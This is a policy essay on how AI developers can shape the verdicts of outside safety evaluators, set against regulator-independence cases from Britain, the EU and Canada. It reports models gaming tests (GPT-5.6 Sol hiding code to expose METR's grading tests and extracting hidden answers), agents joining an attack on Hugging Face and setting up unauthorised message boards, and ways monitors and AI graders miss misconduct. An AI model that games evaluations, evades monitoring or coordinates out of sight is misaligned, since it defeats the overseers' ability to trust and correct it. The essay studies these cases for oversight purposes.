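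Informal pressure is harder to legislate against. Alongside its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), the OBR published a log of its substantive contacts with Treasury ministers, their advisers and their private offices over the preceding eight months. Outsiders can therefore check a written record, which the judges in Accardi's second case lacked, rather than relying only on the forecasters' recollections.

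### Energy regulators and the limits of general policy

The companies that run local electricity networks have no competitors, so a regulator controls what they may charge. EU directives of 2009 and 2019, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Alajarven Sahko and Others* (2025), require each country's regulator to be independent of the industry and the government. Its staff may not "seek or take direct instructions from any government or other public or private entity". Governments may still issue "general policy guidelines", but only if these are "not related to the regulatory powers and duties" that the directives list. Those duties include fixing or approving network charges, or the methods for calculating them.

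The EU rule is stricter than the British one. The Treasury may give the Office for Budget Responsibility guidance about its main duty as long as it doesn't dictate the methods, whereas an EU government's guidelines may not cover the regulator's listed duties at all. The 2019 directive gives security of supply as an example of a subject on which a government might set the policy framework.

A case against Germany tested how far the ban extends. German energy law allowed the federal government to issue ordinances on how the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, should calculate network charges. Some were so detailed that they prescribed price indices for valuing equipment and benchmarks for interest rates, according to *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. The European Commission took Germany to court in 2018. According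 to European Interest's *Energy market rules in Germany, Hungary court controversy*, the Commission complained that the detailed rules left the regulator without full discretion over charges.

These ordinances were general rules, made under an Act of parliament, and did not direct the regulator's handling of any particular company. They would have passed much of the test that the British and Canadian cases suggest. Germany still lost in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided in September 2021. The Court of Justice held that the directives reserved the choice of method to the regulator, so neither the national government nor the national parliament could prescribe it.

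The ruling differs from *Bell Canada*, where binding guidelines left a tribunal independent, because the legislation differed. Canada's Parliament had authorised those guidelines, while the EU's legislators gave the power over method to the regulators themselves. Once a law does that, a general rule from anybody else intrudes on the regulators' power, even if the rule is sensible and favours no one.

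Germany made a serious argument from democracy in its defence. Network charges affect household bills and the property of the companies that collect them. As White & Case explain the German view, parliament binds officials by law and the courts check that they have obeyed. If parliament cannot write the rules for network charges, nobody German voters elected to the national parliament has decided how the charges work.

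The Court answered that the regulator's democratic authority came from the EU's legislative process, which had set sufficiently detailed criteria. The national parliament or government could still appoint the regulator's leaders, and parliament could scrutinise its work. Companies could challenge its decisions before an independent body.

White & Case call the Court's view "highly problematic". They accept that EU rules are detailed on cross-border matters but doubt that the rules give enough guidance elsewhere. They also point out that Germany's Federal High Court reviews the regulator's choices only lightly, so a company that objects to a charge might be challenging a rule that parliament could not set and the courts would hardly examine. Wettengel (2021), in *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*, reported another law firm's warning of a "super-agency" that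 would both write and apply its own rules.

This objection is strong against regulators because they make binding decisions, which a network company, for example, has to obey. An AI evaluator that only publishes a verdict leaves an elected government or an accountable company to decide what to do about it. The objection would be much stronger if a law barred developers from releasing a model until an evaluator had approved it. The evaluator would then hold a veto, and a legislature could reasonably insist on writing the criteria for approval.

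The ruling did not cancel the German ordinances. The Federal High Court had already held that they would apply until the legislature replaced them. The Bundesnetzagentur (2021) accepted that it would have to change how it worked. ACM, the Dutch energy regulator, reached the same conclusion about Dutch rules in *Ruling of the EU Court of Justice has consequences*.

### Influence without an instruction

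A government that may not instruct a regulator can still change the conditions the regulator works under. In 2015 Finland's Energy Authority fixed its methods for controlling network charges for two periods running to the end of 2023. The Finnish parliament amended the electricity law in 2021. The amendments did not change the methods, but the government stated in its bill that it aimed to curb distribution prices, and a parliamentary committee thought it appropriate to intervene in the companies' "unreasonable returns". That December, partway through the second period, the Authority changed its methods. It updated the prices it used to value network equipment and dropped one way of calculating the risk-free interest rate.

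The network companies sued, arguing that the Authority had not decided independently. The Authority replied that the amendments were only general guidelines. According to the Court of Justice, the Finnish court that heard the case thought the statements in the bill seemed to have played a clear role, and asked where permissible guidelines end.

The question is difficult because the politicians may have been right. The committee argued that the equipment prices dated from the start of an eight-year period and no longer reflected real costs. A regulator that had never read the bill might also have updated them. A ban on instructions does not help anyone tell whether a regulator agrees with the government or has obeyed it. The regulator's published reasons would be better evidence, particularly if they relied on cost data and did not mainly cite parliament's aims.

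The ban also leaves a government some control over who runs the regulator. In a 2020 Slovak case, the Court of Justice held that a government may appoint and dismiss the chair as long as it guarantees the authority's independence, according to Agence Europe's *Court states European directive on electricity market does not prohibit a government*. The 2009 directive allows dismissal during a term only for misconduct or for no longer meeting the directive's conditions. But it does not stop ministers from choosing someone whose views they already like, and they may then never need to give an instruction.

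### Canada's published orders

Canada's federal prosecutors work under a director of public prosecutions, who acts "under and on behalf of the Attorney General", a government minister. The attorney general can issue general directives after consulting the director, and can also issue directives on individual cases. Under the *Director of Public Prosecutions Act* (2006), a directive about a specific prosecution "must be in writing and be published in the Canada Gazette", the government's official journal. The attorney general can also take over a prosecution, which also requires a published notice.

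The Act therefore permits what British and EU law try to prevent. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Relationship between the Attorney General and the Director of Public Prosecutions* (2014) explains why. The attorney general needs some power over federal prosecutions because he or she answers to Parliament for them, and compulsory publication is "a strong deterrent against partisan political influence". A minister who wanted to save a friend from trial would have to sign a written order. The service expects the attorney general to use the power sparingly.

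Publication can also improve general guidance. In December 2018 the attorney general published a directive on prosecuting people with HIV who do not disclose their status to sexual partners. HIV Justice Academy's *Director of Public Prosecutions Act* (2018) describes it as reflecting the latest scientific evidence on transmission and the rulings of Canada's Supreme Court. Doctors and defence lawyers could read the directive and compare it with that evidence.

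The deterrent is weaker because either the attorney general or the director may delay publication of a directive about a specific case, in the interests of justice, until that prosecution and any related one have ended. Delay can be justified, for example to protect an investigation. But in February 2019 an MP on the Commons justice committee pointed out a problem with remediation agreements, which are settlements that spare a company a criminal conviction (openparliament.ca, 2019). An order reversing the director's decision might stay secret until a court had accepted the settlement. The minister would still face embarrassment later, but nobody could object in time. If a developer could delay publication of its instructions to an evaluator in the same way, the public might read them only after the model's release.

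The publication rule also covers only directives. The director has to inform the attorney general about cases that raise important questions of general interest, and the two meet regularly, so a minister has many chances to express a view without issuing a directive. The rule also does not require cabinet colleagues to publish what they say to the attorney general. By convention, they may supply relevant facts but must not say what the decision should be. The Act does give the director a good way to respond to a hint, by asking for it in writing. The director can safely do this because the job has a single seven-year term, which the government can end early only for cause and with the support of the House of Commons.

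One exception is that the attorney general cannot direct cases under the Canada Elections Act, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *About the PPSC*. Presumably legislators thought that publishing the attorney general's directions was not enough of a safeguard when politicians might be deciding whether to prosecute themselves or their rivals. A developer has a similar conflict of interest whenever it instructs the people assessing its own model.

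### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving the method (OBR) | Orders about how to forecast, such as what productivity growth to assume | The government's choice of targets and dates, and the assumption that it will carry out its stated policy |
| Banning instructions (EU energy regulators) | Orders from governments or companies, and detailed national rules about method | New laws that make one result more likely, and the choice of a sympathetic chair |
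| Publishing instructions (Canadian prosecutors) | Directives that stay secret after a case has ended | Open orders about a single case, delayed publication and informal hints |

Canada's approach is the hardest to transfer to AI evaluation. When an attorney general openly orders a prosecution, it is still a real prosecution, and voters know whom to blame for it. If a chief executive openly orders an evaluator to report that a model is safe, the report no longer gives the evaluator's own conclusion, so there is no verdict. Publication is more useful for instructions that a developer may have a legitimate reason to give, such as an end date or a ban on testing a system that holds customer data, because readers can take those limits into account.

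A contract could combine these safeguards. It could leave methods and conclusions to the evaluator and forbid the developer to give instructions on either. The developer could still limit scope and timing, provided the evaluator's report listed every limit. These terms would remove the easiest ways to change a verdict secretly, though a developer could still choose a friendly evaluator or offer it more work.

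Whoever writes the target would still have a lot of power. A chancellor can choose an easy one, and the OBR will then have to report that the government is likely to meet it. But the OBR's main duty is to report on whether the public finances are sustainable, whatever the target. So it can find in the same year that the government is meeting its targets and that its debts are becoming unsustainable. An AI evaluator whose contract covers only the developer's own thresholds might have no right to report that a model is dangerous if the model crosses none of them.

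## How a developer's safety policy can settle a verdict in advance

Frontier AI developers usually write the standards used to evaluate their own models. They set these out in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies typically work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that stays below the threshold may never reach the second stage, so the verdict can depend heavily on how the developer worded the threshold months earlier.

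### Thresholds and the people who interpret them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could stand in for rare experts in developing new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, with catastrophic results. The fourth covers models that could automate research, for now mainly AI research. Anthropic deals with other harms separately, so a model could be dangerously good at political manipulation, for example, without crossing any of the four thresholds.

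How a policy defines a threshold can determine whether it counts as crossed, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that the company sees or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and automation could plausibly explain much of that doubling. Readers of an earlier version noticed that "doubling" could refer either to progress in what models can do or to researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what models can do. This is probably the harder condition to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

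In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity by specifying that the threshold compares the pace of AI progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what it would be without AI's help. Suppose AI models have been improving by 10 points a year on a hypothetical index, and progress would now slow to 4 points without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise have been, yet under the July wording the model has not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason, which is sensible, is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may well just continue. But an evaluator who measured AI's contribution perfectly would still have to report that the model was below the threshold.

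Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, makes these interpretations. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review of its risk reports, but review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, or when the trust asks for it. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own verdict can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company has to check it. A doubtful "no" needs checking at least as much as a "yes", but it does not trigger the requirement.

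### When the scoring rule decides

Even a precisely worded threshold needs rules for turning test results into a verdict. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one such rule made a very large difference. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

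The model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating in this model more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

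METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. It also calculated what would happen if it threw such runs away or accepted them as successes. Suppose a safety framework set a threshold of 24 hours. This number is invented, but METR's estimates are real:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Verdict under the invented 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | Below |
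| Run discarded | 71 hours | Above |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Above |

The model and its behaviour are the same in every row. Only the scoring rule changes, and it is a general rule that doesn't mention any model or desired result.

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours with cheating counted as failure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours with the cheating runs discarded. Both intervals include the 24-hour threshold, so the framework would also need a rule for dealing with uncertainty, which a developer could write without mentioning the number 24. A cautious rule would use the top of the interval, which would put the model above the threshold even with cheating counted as failure. A rule that required confidence that the model had crossed the threshold would use the bottom, which would put the model below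 it even with the cheating runs discarded.

Each way of treating cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. The best choice depends on which danger the threshold is meant to detect. Faked results are weak evidence that a model could carry out long research projects, but if the worry is that it could escape its developer's controls, skill at getting round restrictions is part of the danger.

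METR's usual rule can also make a model look safer because it cheated. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring. If two models are equally able and one cheats on the hardest tasks, that model will get the lower score.

I would still call METR's rule legitimate by the standards that courts apply to general policies, and the reasons are fairly specific.

METR had the rule before it saw the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had already applied it to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, excluding the dishonest successes cut the GPT-5.4 estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. METR also published the alternative figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. This was essential, because publishing only the 11.3 hours would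 have misled people even though the rule was fixed and even-handed.

METR used its discretion instead of letting its own rule settle the verdict, which would have been a form of fettering. It judged from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This was reasonable when the main measurement had failed, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement and partly on numbers from the company under evaluation.

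### Significant help below the threshold

The wording of a threshold can matter just as much when nobody disputes the test results. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. In the accompanying safety report, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That seems hard to reconcile with the company's view, in the same report, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could make them considerably more capable.

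Both can be true because CB-2 is about replacing experts. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy's footnotes roughly define a well-resourced team as one that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "a small number" as possibly hundreds. "Otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't shift as newer models become normal.

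Suppose a team with a world-leading specialist has a 10 per cent chance of building a weapon, and a team without one has a 1 per cent chance. A model that triples both chances, to 30 and 3 per cent, provides a large and alarming uplift. But it has not replaced the specialist, because a team with the model and no specialist has only a 3 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent for a team with a specialist and no model.

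Anthropic's strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from an exercise with six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists. Each was paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

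The exercise is weaker evidence of substitution than it first appears, because six teams make a very small sample and they produced plans on paper, whereas CB-2 requires the whole process through to deployment. Anthropic also found the model weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors. It concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, though it might now do so in a few areas. If the threshold had been whether a model could replace a leading specialist in any important step, the same evidence might well have put Mythos 5 over it.

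In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Under that wording, a finding of significant uplift would have nearly settled the verdict, although a moderately resourced state is not quite the same as a well-resourced team. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. It last revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the verdict on Mythos 5, and said the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about.

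A developer can do all of this in good faith. Almost any useful source of information provides some uplift, so a threshold based on uplift needs a fairly arbitrary line between a little and too much. If scarce expertise is the main obstacle to new weapons, it makes sense to ask whether a model removes it. Anthropic also published the uncomfortable finding next to the verdict, called the verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and gave Fable 5 new safeguards that restrict its use for advanced biology.

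The timing is still a weakness. Anthropic revised the threshold before the verdict, but it was presumably already testing the model by then. Outsiders cannot tell whether early results influenced the wording. When a threshold changes during testing, the developer could ask evaluators for a verdict under both versions. Comparing the two would show readers whether the new wording changed the outcome.

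Anthropic also handled doubt differently for the two biological thresholds. It found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and treated the model as having crossed it. It was also unsure about CB-2, but treated the model as not having crossed it. There may be good reasons for the difference, since the evidence for CB-1 could have been stronger. But the definitions don't specify how to decide borderline cases, and a rule for doing so could settle more verdicts than more technical detail would.

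A different CB-2 verdict might not have changed the release. For models above the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, and the new biology safeguards went some way towards that. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. The system card acknowledges that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example through theft. A verdict of "crossed" would therefore have exposed a gap between Anthropic's security and its advice to the industry, although the company has said it cannot promise to follow that advice unilaterally.

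Anthropic reached the same pair of verdicts on the successor model, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

### Detailed rules or room for judgement

Detailed common rules would prevent some of these difficulties. They would make it possible to compare models from different companies, which the Frontier Model Forum says is hard now because these evaluations have no technical standards. They would also reduce the role of personal judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its then-current threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

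The best argument for fixing rules early is that it prevents people from choosing a test after they know the results. If a borderline model could be scored in five defensible and independent ways, each with an even chance of putting it below the threshold, the chance that at least one would give that reassuring result is 31 in 32, or about 97 per cent. Real scoring methods share data and tend to agree more often than independent ones would, so the true figure would be lower. But someone who wants a particular answer needs only one method that gives it, and can defend that method sincerely.

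Much of the case for discretion comes from Anthropic's own history. Its first policy, from 2023, relied on tests that were specified in advance and repeated every three months, with a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models tested and the danger threshold. The company abandoned this approach in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or prove too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly than they could have. The company also did not think the science was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

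Anthropic had some small lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving them. It also replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In both cases, following the policy strictly would probably have produced worse evidence. An old list of required tests might also not have accounted for the kind of cheating METR found.

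These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they apply most strongly to different parts of an evaluation. Evaluators most need discretion when searching for danger, so that they can follow up surprises and discard tests that no longer work. The case for rules is strongest in the steps that turn evidence into a verdict: deciding what the threshold means, how to score misconduct by the model, and what to do when the result is uncertain. A framework could fix those steps in advance and still let evaluators depart from them, provided they also reported the result under the original rule.

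When Anthropic dropped its required tests, its own staff gained the freedom to choose new ones, and company officers kept the final decision. This removed one of the few things that could have kept the company from reaching a convenient verdict. Giving the same freedom to an outside evaluator would have made the verdict more independent.

### What the evaluation standards leave open

Several organisations have tried to describe what evaluators should be free to decide. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent third-party evaluations, goes furthest. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard calls for evaluators to have sufficient access, computing power and time, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

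Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing to an evaluation from setting its framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to analyse the results. In a joint international exercise in 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis. Similarly, an outside evaluator might write every question in a biology test but have no say over the threshold a developer uses to interpret the answers.

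The Frontier Model Forum's report allows outside evaluators two roles. In a confirmatory assessment, they check the developer's work within the developer's framework. They might rerun tests that came out close to a threshold, or point out that a biology test measures general knowledge and little that is relevant to weapons. In a robustness assessment, they choose their own methods. The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold. This makes efficient use of scarce evaluators, but it assumes that the developer has correctly judged how far away the model is.

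The main advice in OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is to match the test to the claim. Evaluators should use the strongest credible harness to find the most a model can do, and hold conditions fixed to compare models. In one example from the playbook, the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), and performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A policy that capped every test at 10 million tokens would apply equally to all models but could keep some of them below a threshold.

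OpenAI leaves most of these choices to evaluators but asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. OpenAI has an interest in the results, but the request seems fairly benign because it only sets a minimum. Evaluators can use something stronger, and a better harness tends to reveal more capability, which makes a reassuring verdict less likely. The playbook also suggests Codex as one option for comparing models from different companies. Competitors have more reason to be wary of that, since a tool built by OpenAI may suit OpenAI's models best.

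The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, completed its *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026. The guidance says evaluators should define what they want to measure before they run any tests, and should apply the same scoring criteria to every model. They may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. They may also refine the scoring of open-ended answers after seeing early results, as long as they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the outcome. Readers could then see whether a late change had moved a model across a threshold.

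UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare, but the guidance has a narrow scope. It covers automated tests, mainly of capabilities, and excludes studies of how much a model helps people. Tests of AI agents, such as METR's, are also formally excluded, although many of the recommended practices apply to them. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether to base a verdict on 11.3 hours or 71 hours, or whether tripling a weapons team's chances should count as crossing a threshold.

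A contract can fill that gap with the developer's definitions or leave the question to the evaluator. Anthropic's terms for external reviewers of its risk reports are better than its compulsory triggers for such reviews. Reviewers assess the strength of the company's reasoning, report any disagreement with its key claims and comment on the overall level of risk. A reviewer could accept that a model falls below CB-2 as Anthropic defines it and still conclude that it is too dangerous.

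## Control over what evaluators can see and test

An outside reviewer who is free to call a model dangerous still needs evidence, and most of it is on the developer's computers. A developer can influence the verdict by limiting access, time or computing power, without changing a threshold or giving anyone an order. These limits can also stop evaluators from following leads that nobody expected when the terms were agreed. The developer may have a good reason for each limit, but evaluators still end up with less evidence.

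### Levels of access

Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, an interface for sending text to a model over the internet and reading its answers. Developers can also give them the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a version of the model without safeguards, or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The deepest access lets evaluators measure the activity inside the model or retrain it.

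Checkpoints matter because an evaluator who receives only the released model might find no trace of what happened earlier in training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which found that the rate at which it wrote about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They also warn that signs of a model covertly pursuing a goal of its own can increase during training and then disappear from its written reasoning, even though the tendency remains.

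Evaluators cannot tell from access to a model alone whether anyone at the company reads the alerts when an AI agent misbehaves. To find out, they need access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three, so that evaluators can check one against another. For example, a policy might require staff to review alerts within a day, while the logs show that reviews take a week and an engineer explains that some alerts never reach the queue.

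### Missing a danger and overstating one

The most obvious risk of shallow access is that evaluators will miss a danger. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator with enough computing power for 20 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it succeed. With 200 attempts, the chance would be 98 per cent. A developer that sets the smaller budget makes a reassuring report about twice as likely as an alarming one, even if it never considered how the budget would affect the result.

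Shallow access can also make a danger look worse than it is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of a model mostly reveal means. Opportunity depends on the developer's monitoring and security. An evaluator who cannot examine these has to guess, and may overstate the danger by assuming they are weak or understate it by accepting the developer's description. METR had evidence on all three and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust.

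When developers give evaluators access voluntarily, the errors left in a finished report will probably tend to understate risk. A developer who reads a draft that exaggerates a risk has a strong reason to hand over the document that corrects it, but much less reason to volunteer one that would make a reassuring draft alarming.

### Three engagements by METR

The terms of access can vary a lot even for a single evaluator. METR (2026) reported in March on its pilot at Anthropic and published the *Frontier Risk Report* in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

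| | Pilot at Anthropic | *Frontier Risk Report* | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three weeks | Assessment window of four weeks, 16 February to 16 March | Two days planned, six spent on site |
| Evaluators | One METR employee | A METR team | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Access | Substantial access to relevant internal systems and information, with staff on hand for questions | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with raw chains of thought, and nonpublic information | About 1,300 agent transcripts, a record of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers |
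| Stated limits | Covered only part of the monitoring and security systems | Any company could withdraw silently; not designed for robust accountability | OpenAI set the dates; no queries to the main model and no direct access to OpenAI's data |

The pilot examined a narrow area in depth. David Rein, the METR employee, found vulnerabilities there, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. He gave Anthropic a 26-page report, but only some of his METR colleagues saw it, and only in redacted form, which limited METR's ability to check his judgement. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR's account does not mention any test of whether staff review alerts and act on them.

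For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent all four companies a detailed questionnaire about their models, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. This is a good way to get comparable answers, but a company cannot report a weakness it has not noticed. METR could compare Anthropic's answers with Rein's findings, but it had done no similar exercise at the other three companies. Companies could also withdraw silently, so readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then dropped out.

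OpenAI had much more influence over the questions in the third engagement. It chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It gave a reason for the starting date, but checking that reason was out of scope. The parties agreed on seven questions about the attack. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plan for preventing a repeat.

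These limits left the investigators without a mandate to pursue an unexpected lead. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests a lasting problem more than an isolated incident in July. The investigators could mention what they had heard, but the agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

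The investigators also saw different transcripts on different visits. On the first two, they had about 285, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will contain too many attackers, because agents that stayed out of the attack left fewer signs to find, and it may miss agents whose misconduct took another form. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the main message board. This fuller set indicated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack.

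METR could test whether the new set of transcripts was complete because it had a second record of the same events. It drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Any evaluator that depends on a developer's selection could use the same method if the developer shares two records that it did not filter in the same way.

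METR wrote that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. On the last visit, for example, it discovered that a word it had taken for a stage in the agents' project was one agent's name. There is no sign that OpenAI held back the fuller data to influence the findings, and it arranged the extra visits after the investigators pointed out gaps. But the investigators needed OpenAI's invitation to return, and they would have had to report on the smaller sample if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

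### AI models as graders and analysts

The investigators used AI agents running on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the OpenAI transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000, and raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Filters meant to stop misuse in hacking interfered with the work until OpenAI provided access without them. A less cooperative developer could have slowed the investigation severely just by leaving its default settings in place.

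About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analysed the attack. METR disclosed some ordinary mistakes in the analysis, such as one agent overlooking a large amount of data and another reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR worried that this could make deception sound innocent, or make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

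Spot checks by people do little to reveal misconduct that an AI grader has missed. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct, and the grader catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 118 transcripts, including the 18 real cases it caught. A person who reads all 118 can remove the false alarms, so the report will not overstate the problem. But the two missed cases are among nearly 9,900 unread transcripts, and a random sample of 100 of those has only about a 2 per cent chance of including either one. A better check is to add transcripts known to contain misconduct and count how many of them the grader flags.

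Developers have the same difficulty, since they use their own models to score other models during training. Charnock and colleagues warn that such graders can be biased or easy to fool, and might even help the model in training hide its faults. They describe an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment in it. An outside evaluator who reuses a developer's grader may miss the same faults the developer missed. Using a competitor's model as a second grader would help, though few developers would want to send it their transcripts. An openly available model run on-site might be an acceptable compromise.

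Automated graders can be less reliable for some people's concerns than for others. In the 2025 international exercise that included Kenya's AI Safety Institute, they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. No Indian institute belonged to the group. Kenya's researchers checked Kiswahili, but the lead institutes had supplied the scoring tools. The people best placed to notice the errors therefore had little control over those tools.

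### Designing the test without owning the means to run it

Adan and colleagues found a broader pattern of this kind across 12 African evaluation projects from between late 2022 and the end of 2025. For each project, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to models. They also rated how far the African evaluators could choose their subject, run and repeat their tests, and publish without needing anyone's goodwill. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

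An African research community designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. Another project, IrokoBench, depended on five short-term sources of computing power. Only two projects earned a high independence rating. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a foundation grant, and a South African team used its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers.

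Twelve projects are too few for a statistical result, and the researchers do not claim one. They chose the cases from public documents, so the sample may not be representative. The finding is also partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. None of the projects had documented access to an unreleased model. Evaluators of frontier AI need this access most, and only the developer can provide it.

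To see whether poverty explained the pattern, they also coded 29 records of what each national institute did in three international exercises. Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running the models, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

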